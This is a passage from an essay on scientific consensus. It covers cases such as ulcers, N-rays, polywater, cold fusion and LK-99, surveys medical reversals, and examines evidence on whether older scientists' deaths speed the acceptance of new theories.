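The delay harmed patients. PLOS gives a death rate from peptic ulcers of around 5 in 100,000 people. An annual rate like that would mean 10,000 deaths a year in a country of 200 million. Antibiotics would not have prevented all of them, since smoking and painkillers such as aspirin also cause ulcers. Many patients also had a nerve cut to treat what was really an infection.

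### Neglected, refused or premature

*Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986) distinguishes discoveries that scientists passively neglect from those they actively resist. Its best-known example of neglect is Mendel's work on inheritance in peas. *The Long Neglect of Genetic Discoveries and the Criterion of Prematurity* (Glass, 1974) points out that the journal that published Mendel's work circulated quite widely and that at least two botanists cited him, although the neglect is usually blamed on his being an obscure monk in an obscure journal. Plant breeders were preoccupied with the origin of species, so they cared about crosses between species and saw little of general interest in varieties of pea. Nobody stated a serious objection to Mendel's ratios, so nobody did the work that might have answered one. Thirty-five years passed before three botanists independently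 found the same rules in other plants.

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the share of mothers who died fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Many leading obstetricians heard of this and openly rejected his explanation, that doctors carried "cadaverous particles" from the dissecting room. The explanation was incomplete, so they had some grounds for doubt. But they could have tested the handwashing separately within months, in any large hospital and at almost no risk, and more women died while they argued about the theory.

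In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent gave a more general account of such cases. He called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. Mendel's discrete units of heredity fit this definition, because nobody in 1865 knew of anything in the cell that behaved like them. By 1900 biologists had watched chromosomes divide, which gave the units a possible location in the cell.

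Stent's main example was Oswald Avery, who showed with two colleagues in 1944 that DNA could transfer a hereditary trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Chemists then thought DNA was four units repeated in a fixed order, so it was hard to see how it could carry information. At a 1950 symposium celebrating fifty years of genetics, only one essayist made more than a passing reference to Avery's finding. Geneticists took it up after 1952, when Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase showed that a virus injects mainly its DNA, not its protein, into the bacteria it infects.

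Stent thought scientists are right to ignore premature claims, and he applied this view to one that was still unresolved. Some psychologists had reported that an untrained animal could acquire a memory from an extract of a trained animal's tissue. Few neurophysiologists checked, and Stent saw no point in their doing so even if the reports were true, because they could not have connected the result to anything they knew.

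This is a reasonable way for one busy scientist to choose experiments, but it is a doubtful rule for a whole field, because it sorts claims by whether researchers can use them rather than by whether they are true. Unconnected claims are probably false more often than others, so the rule will filter out some errors. Hook defends it on roughly these grounds, and says that scientists may ignore a premature claim until supporting work of a different kind appears. But if everyone follows the rule, that work will appear only by luck.

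Whether an idea is premature also depends on who is judging it. Continental drift clashed with American geologists' account of how mountains float, but Holmes could connect it to radioactivity without much trouble. The bacterial theory of ulcers looked refuted but was not premature, because medicine had accepted since the nineteenth century that bacteria cause diseases.

Glass agreed that Stent's definition fit Mendel's work but not that it fit Avery's. He had been present in 1946 when Avery's group spoke at Cold Spring Harbor, the centre of the new genetics of bacteria, and he remembered great interest and wide discussion. The geneticists' main worry was that a trace of protein in the DNA might be responsible for the effect. Over the next few years researchers purified the DNA further and transferred a second trait, resistance to penicillin. They also found similar transfers in other species.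 An enzyme that destroys DNA stopped the effect, but enzymes that break down protein did not. Glass thought that eight years was fast for all this, and that Avery's result had lacked generality.

If Glass is right, the delay over DNA was the most useful one described here. The sceptics had named a specific mistake Avery could have made, and the experiments would have exposed it if he had.

Zuckerman and Lederberg also describe the opposite case, the "postmature" discovery, which scientists could have made and understood much earlier. Their example is sexual reproduction in bacteria. Lederberg demonstrated it with Edward Tatum in 1946, about two months after arriving in Tatum's laboratory, but Zuckerman and Lederberg judge that the experiment was feasible by 1908. Bacteriologists had never looked because they assumed that bacteria only divide. Lederberg may not be the most neutral judge of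 whether his own discovery was overdue, but the ulcer bacterium also seems to have been a postmature discovery.

### Useful years and lost years

Each delay divides roughly into years when researchers were doing work that could have exposed a false theory and years when they mostly were not. The dates below are approximate.

| Idea | Years that tested or improved it | Years that mostly postponed it |
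|---|---|---|
| Heliocentrism | 1570s to 1680s, from Brahe's measurements to Newton | 1543 to 1570s, plus the wait to publish Horrocks |
| Continental drift | 1920s debate; mid-1950s to 1966 | 1933 to mid-1950s |
| Bacterial cause of ulcers | Early 1900s replications; early 1980s to 1994 | 1940s to 1979 |
| DNA as genetic material | 1944 to 1952 | Few or none |
| Mendel's laws | 1900 onwards | 1865 to 1900 |

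In the three twentieth-century cases, the final period of useful work lasted about eight to twelve years, but the total delay ranged from eight years to more than a century. The delays also had different causes. Geologists in 1940 could not yet have surveyed the seafloor in enough detail, so being more open-minded would have improved their judgement more than their evidence. Doctors in 1940 already had the stain, the microscope and the patients they needed to gather theirs.

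## False ideas that were accepted early or stopped

Resistance to the idea that a bacterium causes ulcers did harm because the idea was right. But most new ideas are wrong, and the case for slow consensus depends on what happens to those. Scientists accepted some false ideas within a few years and kept them for decades. Other false ideas led to hundreds of papers, but scientists rejected them before they reached the textbooks.

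### Protein as fuel

In 1842 Justus von Liebig proposed that protein supplies the energy for muscular work. *Bodies, Sport and Science in the Nineteenth Century* explains that, in his model, muscles broke down chemically as they worked, and the body rebuilt them from dietary protein during rest. Athletes readily believed this because they already favoured high-protein diets. People doing hard work also had urea, a waste product of protein, in their urine. For some time physiologists accepted the theory almost without question.

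In 1865 Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus tested the idea that protein fuels muscular work by climbing the Faulhorn, a Swiss mountain, on a diet without protein. They measured the nitrogen in their urine to work out how much protein their bodies had broken down. Fick weighed 66 kilograms and climbed about 1,950 metres, which takes at least 300 kilocalories of work. He had broken down about 37 grams of protein, enough to supply roughly 160 kilocalories. Muscles also lose most of their energy as heat, so his body must have used far more than 300 kilocalories, mostly from fat and carbohydrate.

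Hu says that the correction took a century, but it was much faster among physiologists. In 1881, Ormsby wrote in *The Effect of Muscular Exertion on Proteid Metabolism* that scientists had almost universally accepted that exertion does not noticeably increase the breakdown of protein, although they still disagreed about where muscular energy came from. The belief lasted longest among the public. Liebig's meat extract, launched in the same year as the climb, kept selling although it contained hardly any protein.

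The worse delay came before the climb, when nobody did a decisive test for 23 years, although the necessary chemistry was available for most of that time. Textbooks could have contained this error only by waiting more than two decades to mention it.

### Lobotomy

The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz published his first results from operating on the frontal lobes of psychiatric patients in 1936. He reported that seven of his 20 patients recovered completely, seven improved mildly and six did not improve (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025, *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery*). He had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how many would have improved without the operation. In 1937 Moniz called the operation "always safe" and cited no adverse events, as *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* points out.

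Walter Freeman and James Watts performed the first American lobotomy later in 1936, on a depressed woman named Alice Hammatt. Six days after the operation, she was disoriented and agitated and had trouble with language, but it was considered a success. Freeman and Watts advised surgeons to reserve lobotomy for severe cases that had not responded to other treatment. Hospitals used it far more widely, partly because they had few alternatives and too many patients, according to *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*. Moniz won the Nobel Prize in 1949.

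No single trial ended lobotomy, and doctors gave it up mainly because the first antipsychotic drugs gave them an alternative in the 1950s. The *Dromokaition Psychiatric Hospital of Athens* history records that the hospital introduced lobotomy in 1948 and gradually abandoned it during the following decade. Its patients were lucky that it started twelve years after Moniz first reported the operation, which counts in favour of slow adoption. But a hospital that waited twelve years for every new treatment would also have delayed giving its patients the drugs.

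### Genes for depression

From the 1990s, psychiatric geneticists looked for the causes of depression in "candidate genes", whose known functions suggested a possible role. The favourite was a variant of the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. Early studies reported a link between the variant and depression, but replications gave inconsistent results. In 2003 an influential paper offered a possible explanation, reporting that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the variant. The paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018.

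According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for links to depression by 2013 but had produced few robust findings. Most of the studies were far too small. Among studies of genes and environments published between 2000 and 2009, the median sample was 345 people. Detecting even the strongest single effect found in a later scan of the whole genome takes about 34,000 people. In that decade, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate them, and the replications that failed had larger samples than those that succeeded.

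In 2019 a team of geneticists tested the 18 genes most studied for links to depression, in samples of between 62,000 and 443,000 people. As a group, these genes had no stronger link to depression than other genes did, and the team found no sign that stress caused the most-studied variants to affect depression. Critics often say large studies measure depression too crudely, so the team simulated a study in which half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma were random. That study would still have detected an effect large enough to show up in a study of 1,000 people.

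Building the tools took some of the 16 years between the stress paper and this test. Cheap genome-wide scans were not available in the early years, and the UK Biobank, which supplied much of the data, recruited its half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010. But many researchers kept publishing small studies during those years. The appeal to stress also resembles the patches that Lakatos distrusted, since it protected the hypothesis from failed replications and then failed its own large tests. In 2026, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* still reviewed interactions between candidate genes and exercise, although it warned that any single variant was unlikely to have a large, repeatable effect.

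People were slow to give up each of these three errors once they had based diets, operating theatres or research careers on it. The errors were also easily accepted at first, because each fitted what its field already believed. Muscle is largely protein, and psychiatrists already gave serotonin a leading role in depression. Palmer's report that ulcer patients had no stomach bacteria also fitted existing beliefs. Conservative scientists are wary of strange claims, so they may accept a false claim that looks familiar.

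### N-rays

Strange claims have often met more resistance. In early 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He detected it by watching a faint spark or a line of phosphorescent paint become slightly brighter. Several laboratories, mostly in France, confirmed the effect. Many skilled physicists saw nothing, among them Rubens and Lummer, who had tested Planck's formula a few years earlier. MIT Libraries (2011) counts nearly 300 articles on N-rays by 1906.

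Failed replications did not settle the matter, because supporters could say that the critics' eyes were not sensitive enough. The successful ones were weak too, since they usually relied on the same judgement of brightness by someone who knew what to expect. In September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and ran tests in which the observers did not know what he had done. His letter to *Nature*, reprinted by Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, describes several:

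- Wood asked the observers to say when his hand was blocking the rays. Their answers bore no relation to its movements.
- He placed a prism in the dark and asked which way it faced. They were wrong all three times. A guesser would do that once in eight attempts, but these observers claimed to locate bands of N-rays to within a tenth of a millimetre.
- He secretly removed the prism, which supposedly spread the rays into those bands. The observer went on finding the bands in the same places.
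- He replaced a steel file, supposedly a source of the rays, with a piece of wood. The observer noticed no difference.

Wood also proposed a test that did not depend on eyesight. One person would photograph the spark through screens that either blocked or passed the rays, without knowing which screen was in place, while another kept the record. He thought a day of this would settle the question. According to the historian Mary Jo Nye, the French Academy received only one more report confirming the rays after his letter.

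### Polywater

In 1962 the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin reported that water vapour condensing in hair-thin glass tubes formed an unusually dense liquid. Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) describes how Boris Deryagin, a prominent Moscow chemist, took over the work and found that the liquid froze at about −40°C and boiled near 200°C. A British laboratory used the same methods and confirmed many of these properties. In June 1969 an American team reported in *Science* that the liquid's spectrum matched that of no known substance, and suggested that the water molecules had linked into a polymer.

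Sceptics had a good theoretical objection to polywater. If it was the most stable form of water, as Deryagin believed, ordinary water should turn into it on contact, but the oceans had not changed. However, the tubes yielded too little liquid for a full chemical analysis, so supporters could keep measuring its properties without learning what was in it.

By April 1970 the American team was struggling to repeat its result. Denis Rousseau, a 29-year-old researcher at Bell Labs, had found high concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride in his samples. He then wrung the sweat from his T-shirt after a game of handball and measured its spectrum, which matched that of polywater. He published the comparison in January 1971. The same year, *The spectra of polywater* (Gardiner, Mansfield and Willing, 1971) reported that no polywater formed when the apparatus had been steamed thoroughly. The evidence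 led Deryagin, the theory's leading supporter, to concede two years later.

Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, lists 55 publications on polywater from 1962 to 1968, another 55 in 1969 and 132 in 1970. For the first seven years the claim spread slowly, and nobody refuted it. It lasted only about 19 months after the American paper made it famous. The claim did less damage while it was obscure, but chemists who could have found the contamination also didn't examine it.

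### Cold fusion and LK-99

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current through heavy water using a palladium electrode and reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Physicists objected that even one watt of ordinary fusion of this kind would release nearly a trillion neutrons a second. That much radiation would kill anyone who stayed beside the jar for an hour or so, but both chemists were healthy.

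Supporters answered that this might be a new kind of fusion, so experimenters still had to check. A group at the California Institute of Technology built similar cells, looked for heat, neutrons and other products of fusion, and reported on 1 May that it had found none. It also reported that poor stirring could make a cell seem to give off extra heat. Physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that a peak in the published gamma-ray data had the wrong shape to come from neutrons. Thirty years later, researchers funded by Google looked again and found no evidence of cold fusion.

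Most physicists had lost interest by the summer of 1989, but researchers kept publishing papers. Ackermann lists 246 for that year, 320 for 1990 and 20 as late as 2001. Critics presumably wrote some of them. A field can reject a claim without persuading everyone who works on it, and in this case a small group continued.

Scientists rejected the claim about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, even faster. On 22 July 2023 a group in Seoul posted two papers online claiming that the compound conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure. The group's main evidence was a sharp drop in resistance near 105°C and a sample that partly floated above a magnet.

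The samples contained copper sulfide as an impurity, and the chemist Prashant Jain pointed out that copper sulfide changes its structure at almost exactly that temperature. Researchers in Beijing measured the impurity and found a similar drop in resistance. By mid-August a group at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart had grown pure crystals without any sulfur, which were insulators. Other groups traced the floating to ordinary magnetism.

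### What stopped them

| Claim | Announced | Test that did most to refute it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays | Early 1903 | Blind trials in Blondlot's laboratory | About 18 months |
| Polywater | 1962, but little known until 1969 | Comparison with the spectrum of sweat | Almost 9 years, or 19 months from the 1969 paper |
| Cold fusion | March 1989 | Searches for heat and fusion products in rebuilt cells | 39 days |
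| LK-99 | July 2023 | Pure crystals grown without sulfur | Just over three weeks |

Quick, independent testing stopped all four ideas. The best tests could catch errors that earlier confirmations had shared, such as those caused by an observer's expectations or a dirty tube. Waiting would not have caught these errors, and it did not catch the one behind polywater.

Established theory made many physicists suspicious of these claims, which gave them a reason to test them. That is a benefit of scepticism rather than slowness, because sceptics can work fast. Slow textbooks did keep N-rays out of the curriculum until Wood had done his tests, but for that purpose they needed to wait only as long as the replication lag, which was 18 months for N-rays and three weeks for LK-99. Any further waiting would have kept out only claims that had survived testing.

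These four claims were unusually easy to disprove because they were famous, the effects they described were large, and a rival laboratory could often check them with equipment it already had. The candidate gene claims were harder to test because each supposed effect was small and a proper test needed tens of thousands of people. False claims about small effects, which attract less attention, are probably far more common than famous ones about large effects.

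### Counting reversals in medicine

Several groups of doctors have counted medical reversals, because a handful of famous cases can't show how often fields accept errors. A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that a practice already in use is no better than doing less or using an older treatment. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, went through every original article published in one leading journal from 2001 to 2010. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched randomised trials in three journals and removed 19 apparent reversals that systematic reviews contradicted. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counted reversals in cancer journals.

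| Count | Reversals | Share of all studies of medical practices | Share of studies that tested an established practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 11% of 1,344 | 40% of 363 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 13% of 3,017 | 24% of 1,644 |
| Cancer journals | 64 | 4% of 1,542 | 13% of 495 |

The last column is more useful, because a trial of a new drug cannot reverse anything. The share of all medical practice that is wrong could still be much lower than 40%, because researchers rarely spend millions testing a practice that nobody doubts, and editors may prefer trials that overturn something.

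Some of the reversals are also weakly supported. One of the 396 concerns breast screening for women in their forties. In the trial, death from breast cancer was 17% less common among women offered screening, but the uncertainty range was from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. The trial failed to prove a benefit, but one may still exist. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the reversals and were inconclusive on 28%, and nobody had reviewed the rest.

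One of the more convincing examples is the pulmonary artery catheter, which hospitals began using in patients with heart failure in the 1970s. A trial published in 2005 found that the catheter did not help patients live longer, and that 21.9% of those who had one suffered adverse events, compared with 11.5% of those who did not. Three decades of use had not revealed this. Herrera-Perez and colleagues add that doctors resist giving up a practice even after such a trial, and they recommend testing treatments before they spread.

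*Evidence reversals in primary care research*, by Ruchon, Grad and colleagues, gives that advice some support. It compared the results of 408 trials, already screened for quality and relevance, with the evidence 12 to 17 years later. Only 9% had reversed. About half of those had first favoured a treatment that later proved no better, and the other half had wrongly found no difference, so waiting would have spared patients some errors but denied them about as many benefits. The 9% may be too low, because it counts trials that nobody followed up as not reversed. But the study suggests that a good initial test protects patients better than long use does.

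### Did chemists drop phlogiston too soon?

Fields can accept errors too early, and they can also abandon useful theories too early. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. They thought a metal was a powdery "calx" combined with phlogiston, which escaped when the metal burned. Lavoisier argued instead that the burning metal combined with oxygen from the air, and most chemists took his side during the 1780s and 1790s.

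The philosopher Hasok Chang argued in *Is Water H2O?* (2012) that chemists should have kept both phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's system. Lavoisier could easily explain why metals gain weight when they burn, which was awkward for a theory in which they lose phlogiston. But chemists who believed in phlogiston could explain why metals resemble one another by saying that all metals contained it. Lavoisier's system, in which each metal was a separate element, had no explanation for the resemblance. Chang also suggested that further work on phlogiston might have led chemists sooner to ideas like chemical energy and the electron.

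Lavoisier's system had its own errors. He listed heat as an element and believed that all acids contain oxygen. Around 1810 Humphry Davy gave strong evidence that hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen. Chemists who adopted the whole system had therefore accepted at least two false ideas along with a correct one.

The philosopher Martin Kusch replied in 2015 that chemists had overwhelmingly good reasons to prefer Lavoisier, and that Chang had reduced a many-sided debate to a contest between two systems. Geoffrey Blumenthal and James Ladyman added in 2017 that phlogiston theory had split into several versions by then, each with serious problems. Historians also dispute whether the change was fast. Chang thinks many chemists held out for longer than is usually claimed, while Kusch finds the evidence for this weak.

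The critics seem right that most chemists chose well. Chang's case is stronger as an argument for having a few chemists keep working on the losing theory, which would have taken little effort. Davy himself considered reviving phlogiston, so the old theory may have made it easier for him to question the new one. But it was his experiments on acids that exposed Lavoisier's mistake, and it is not clear that a longer wait for consensus in the 1780s would have made them happen sooner.

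### The missing failures

All these cases reached historians because something dramatic happened. Suppose scientists in a field encounter 100 true ideas and 900 false ones, and reject nine-tenths of each, 90 true and 810 false, without looking at the evidence. Decades later, historians can write about up to 90 people whose true ideas were rejected, but few will write about the 810 whose ideas were false. The scientists will seem to have been biased against true ideas, even though they rejected true and false ones at the same rate.

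A hypothetical field considers 100 true ideas and 900 false ones, and rejects half of the true ideas but 99% of the false ones. Historians will find the 50 true ideas it rejected but very little trace of the 891 false ones. Their books would look much the same if the field were less selective, so we can't tell from a list of resisted truths how selective a field is.

The list of stopped errors is skewed too, because N-rays and polywater had to become popular before anyone would refute them in public. The list omits errors that a referee or a colleague stopped quickly, and errors that everyone still believes. The medical counts avoid some of this bias by starting from journal issues instead of famous cases, but most of the reversals concern claims that medicine had already accepted. Prasad and colleagues also give some evidence about claims stopped before that point. Of 981 articles that tested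 a new practice, 165 found it no better than the existing one, but nobody knows how many failed trials of new practices never reached the journal.

To estimate how selective a delay is, researchers would need a sample built in roughly this way:

1. List every claim that scientists in a field put forward in certain years, before anyone knows its fate. This must include rejected manuscripts, failed grant applications and conference talks that led nowhere.
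2. Record when, if ever, the field began to build on each claim.
3. Choose claims at random and test them with good modern methods, including the ones that nobody took seriously.
4. Compare claims that moved quickly with similar claims that moved slowly for reasons unrelated to their truth, such as a journal's backlog.

The fourth step is necessary because a field may accept true claims more often simply because they start with better evidence. The delay's contribution is only the improvement over what a faster process would have achieved.

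The sample would have to be large. Suppose delay held back 40% of false claims and 30% of true ones, and the researchers could tell which claims it had held back. They would need about 360 claims of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a tenth of new claims are true, they would have to follow about 3,600 to get 360 true ones. They would also have to pay for hundreds of careful tests of ideas that almost everyone expects to fail.

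## The age and death of scientists

Nobody seems to have built a sample like that, but researchers have measured the retirements and deaths of scientists, which occur during every long delay. If Planck was right, these departures finally allow a field to accept a new theory. Generational turnover could correct errors only if it changed what fields believe and favoured true theories over false ones.

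Turnover alone changes a field's views slowly. Suppose careers last 40 years and a field has equal numbers of people at every stage, so that a quarter are replaced each decade. If no member ever changed their mind and every newcomer accepted the new theory, its supporters would need 20 years to become a majority and 36 to reach 90%. Growth speeds up the change. In a field that doubles every 15 years, about 44% of the members at the end of a decade arrived during it.

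Most American geologists still rejected moving continents in the early 1960s, and the great majority accepted them by the early 1970s. That is too fast for generational replacement alone, so many must have changed their minds. The forty years before 1966 fit Planck's principle even less well. Nearly everyone practising geology at the time of the 1926 symposium had retired or died by 1966, but the Americans who replaced them had learned geology from opponents of continental drift and rejected it much as their teachers had.

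Planck's own quarrel is also a poor example. His leading opponent, Ostwald, was only five years older than he was, and Boltzmann, whose work settled the dispute, was fourteen years older.

### Who accepts a new theory first

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin put his hopes in "young and rising naturalists". David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond's *Planck's Principle* (1978) examined how British scientists of different ages had responded. Most of the scientists studied had accepted evolution by 1869, and age had little to do with how quickly they accepted it. The few who still held out were almost ten years older on average. An article in Hektoen International, which puts the sample at 78 scientists, reports that age had no influence, but that ignores the holdouts. Their deaths may have completed the consensus, though most of their colleagues had already joined it.

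In *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980), Diamond classified 117 economic historians from a 1977 directory by whether they had adopted cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history. Birth year made a statistically significant difference but explained less than 10% of the variance in adoption.

Even a share that small could mean a gap between younger and older historians that anyone in the field would notice. If half of all economic historians used the method and age explained as much as 10% of the variance, about 66% of the younger half would use it, compared with 34% of the older half. The gap need not come from stubbornness, since younger historians could learn the method as students, while older ones had to learn it in mid-career.

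In a 1988 study, the sociologist Peter Messeri found that the earliest adopters of plate tectonics tended to be senior scientists. He used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to date when each began to work on the assumption that continents move. Those who did so by 1963 had careers 19 years longer, on average, than those who had not. For those who switched in 1964, the gap was 23 years. The gap narrowed once opinion began to shift in 1966, then reversed as younger scientists joined in large numbers.

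Messeri attributed this to the risk of adopting the theory at the time. When most colleagues think an idea is absurd, supporting it can damage a career, and a professor with a secure post has less to lose than someone looking for a first job. Once the idea is respectable, the risk disappears, and younger scientists adopt it faster because they have less invested in the old one. H. Gilman McCann's work on French chemists shows a similar sequence. The first converts to Lavoisier's oxygen theory, in the 1770s, were middle-aged men close to him, and younger chemists led its adoption only after 1785.

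The early adopters in Messeri's sample were few, and the pattern of older scientists accepting drift first had exceptions elsewhere. Harry Hess was in his fifties when he revived drift, but Fred Vine was still a graduate student in Britain when he helped predict the magnetic stripes. If Messeri is right, turnover hinders the acceptance of a true theory at the stage when support matters most. A wave of retirements among American geologists in 1963 would have removed a disproportionate number of those who already accepted that continents move.

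These studies all follow ideas that succeeded, so they can't show whether older scientists were also slow to accept bad ones.

### When a star dies

A study of actual deaths gives Planck's principle more support. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin began with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their grants, citations, patents, prizes or academy memberships. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and 185 died suddenly.

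The researchers then had to define each star's field. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, was the senior author of 12 papers in his last five years. For each paper, the researchers collected the articles that PubMed, a database of biomedical research, lists as related. PubMed's software compares the words in titles and abstracts, along with subject keywords that professional indexers assign. It takes no account of who cites or works with whom, so a star's friends were no more likely than strangers to end up in the field. One of Herskowitz's papers, on how yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles. The researchers treated each paper's set of related articles as a separate small field, which gave them 3,076 fields for the 452 stars.

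Fields also grow and shrink for reasons unrelated to anyone's death, so the researchers looked for comparison papers. These came from the same journal and year as a dead star's paper, had similar numbers of authors and citations, and had a living star of about the same age as senior author. One match for the yeast paper was a study of the hepatitis C virus. The full search produced 31,142 control fields.

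They then compared how output changed in the two groups, leaving out the star's own papers. Output by the star's co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the control fields, while output by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The co-authors had written only about a ninth of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, which could be chance. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) followed the same pattern. The gap between the groups appeared only after the deaths and widened for years, which is good evidence that the deaths caused it.

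The 8.6% increase in outsiders' papers is relative to the control fields. Output in both groups tended to peak about two years before the death, or the matching date for a living star, and then decline. If outsiders' papers fell from ten a year to eight in the control fields, an 8.6% increase would mean they fell to about 8.7 in the fields that had lost a star. An average field had about three outsiders' papers a year, so the increase comes to only one extra paper every three or four years, or roughly two a year across all of one star's fields.

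However, the increase was much larger among papers that later became highly cited.

| Where outsiders' papers ranked in long-run citations | Change relative to control fields |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The other three are hard to explain as chance.

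This result supports Planck less clearly than the paper's title suggests. Planck expected a new generation to take over, but most of the growth came from scientists who had previously done little or nothing in the star's field, and many of them were not beginners. The effect also came mainly from stars who died relatively young. When older stars died, the change was small and uncertain, which fits poorly with the idea that older scientists hold back new theories.

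The newcomers worked on their fields' central questions using more recent ideas from elsewhere, but they did not replace one theory with another. If their work had made older work obsolete, later papers would have cited it instead of its predecessors. Azoulay and colleagues checked for this pattern and found no radical disruption. Planck was describing the defeat of an old theory, whereas these fields mostly gained new approaches alongside the old ones.

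### Why outsiders had stayed away

Few stars held positions that would have let them keep newcomers out by rejecting their grants and papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders stayed out mostly because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. In support of this, outsiders' papers increased by 13% after the deaths of stars with above-median citations, and by 4%, an uncertain estimate, after the deaths of the rest.

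A star's collaborators may also have discouraged entry. Among the most-cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by 14% where few collaborators had served on NIH panels, but showed no sign of rising where more had. Entry also tended to be lower in fields whose members mostly worked with one another. Several of these differences could be due to chance, and the fields may have differed in other ways.

Stars may still block newcomers less visibly, because one who never joins a panel can still referee papers anonymously and advise on hiring. Alternatively, the star may have been discouraging duplicate work rather than suppressing new ideas. When a leading laboratory closes, its unsolved problems become available, and an outsider whom the star would have beaten to a solution may now get there first. But someone taking over the star's unfinished problems would probably cite the star, and newcomers' papers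 that did so increased by only 8%, while those that did not increased by 16%. This is some evidence against the second explanation.

The scientists who entered the star's field published no more in total than before. Their papers there at least partly replaced papers they would have written in other fields, so science gained only if the new work was better than the work it replaced. Azoulay and colleagues call the effect on welfare ambiguous. They add that a gatekeeper may help a young field by getting its members to build on shared methods, and that the chance to lead a field may encourage scientists to take risks early on.

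### Does turnover favour true theories?

Even if star scientists had been keeping new ideas out, more papers and citations would not show that those ideas were true. Citations measure how much other scientists used a paper, and scientists can use a false paper heavily, as they did with the 2003 paper on stress, genes and depression.

Death also removes the defenders of true theories. Wegener died in 1930 and du Toit in 1948, well before most geologists accepted that continents move, while their opponent Jeffreys lived for two decades after the question was settled. Mendel died 16 years before other botanists rediscovered his laws.

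The effect of turnover on a field's beliefs depends on how newcomers choose between theories. Suppose 80% of a field holds the old theory and 20% the new one. Over ten years, newcomers replace a quarter of each camp, and the remaining members don't change their minds.

| How newcomers choose | Support for the new theory after ten years, if it is right | Support for it if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
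| They copy their teachers | 20% | 20% |
| 80% of them choose whatever is new | 35% | 35% |
| 80% choose the new theory if it is right, 10% if it is wrong | 35% | 17.5% |

Turnover corrects errors only in the last row. In the second row, it helps when the new theory is right but does as much harm when it is wrong, as most new theories are.

Some evidence supports the first two rows. American geologists handed down their rejection of continental drift for forty years, and established scientists in any field train newcomers and help decide which of them get jobs. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* compares researchers of different ages using the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946. Younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas, and the teams most likely to do so had a young first author and a more experienced last author. The study did not measure whether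 those ideas were correct.

The last row rests mainly on argument. Newcomers have no reputation staked on the old theory, so they may find it easier to admit that it has failed, but they may also know less about why people accepted it. The newsletter essay *Science Progresses One Funeral At A Time* suggests that older scientists saw the theory succeed firsthand, while younger ones know its successes mostly from textbooks and spend their own careers struggling with its anomalies. If so, each generation has a lopsided view of the evidence, and younger scientists will judge the theory more accurately if it is failing but less accurately if the anomalies are just hard puzzles.

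Researchers could test this by trying to replicate claims that outsiders published after a star's death and claims that the star's collaborators published in the same field. If the outsiders' claims held up more often, the star had probably been discouraging work that was more reliable than the field's own. If both held up equally often, the death made the field more varied but not more accurate.

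Persuasion is more likely to favour the truth than the deaths of older scientists, which happen regardless of the evidence. Many of the geologists in Messeri's study changed their minds just after the magnetic surveys. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier uses this case, and the quick acceptance of Lavoisier's and Darwin's main ideas, to argue that the vast majority of scientists change their minds when the arguments are good. His examples are all theories that turned out largely right, but they show that a scientific consensus can change before a generation dies.

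The benefit of a star scientist's departure may also be temporary. "The blocked contributors of today will be those doing the blocking tomorrow," Azoulay told the American Economic Association. Even newcomers who gained their standing by being right can later use it to protect a false idea.

### An older workforce

American scientists are getting older. The average age at which researchers won their first major NIH grant rose from 35.7 in 1980 to 43 in 2016. Until 1994, US universities could make professors retire at 70. The economists David Blau and Bruce Weinberg estimated in 2017 that later retirement explained about 8% of the rise in scientists' average age since 1993. The ageing of the large baby-boom generation explained much more.

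This would be a serious problem if a field's consensus could change only when its members were replaced. Consensus mostly doesn't seem to work that way, so bringing back compulsory retirement looks like a weak remedy. About 85% of the star scientists in the study by Azoulay and colleagues died before age 70, and the deaths of the older ones made little difference. Retirement would also remove some of the people who risk the least by supporting an unpopular theory.

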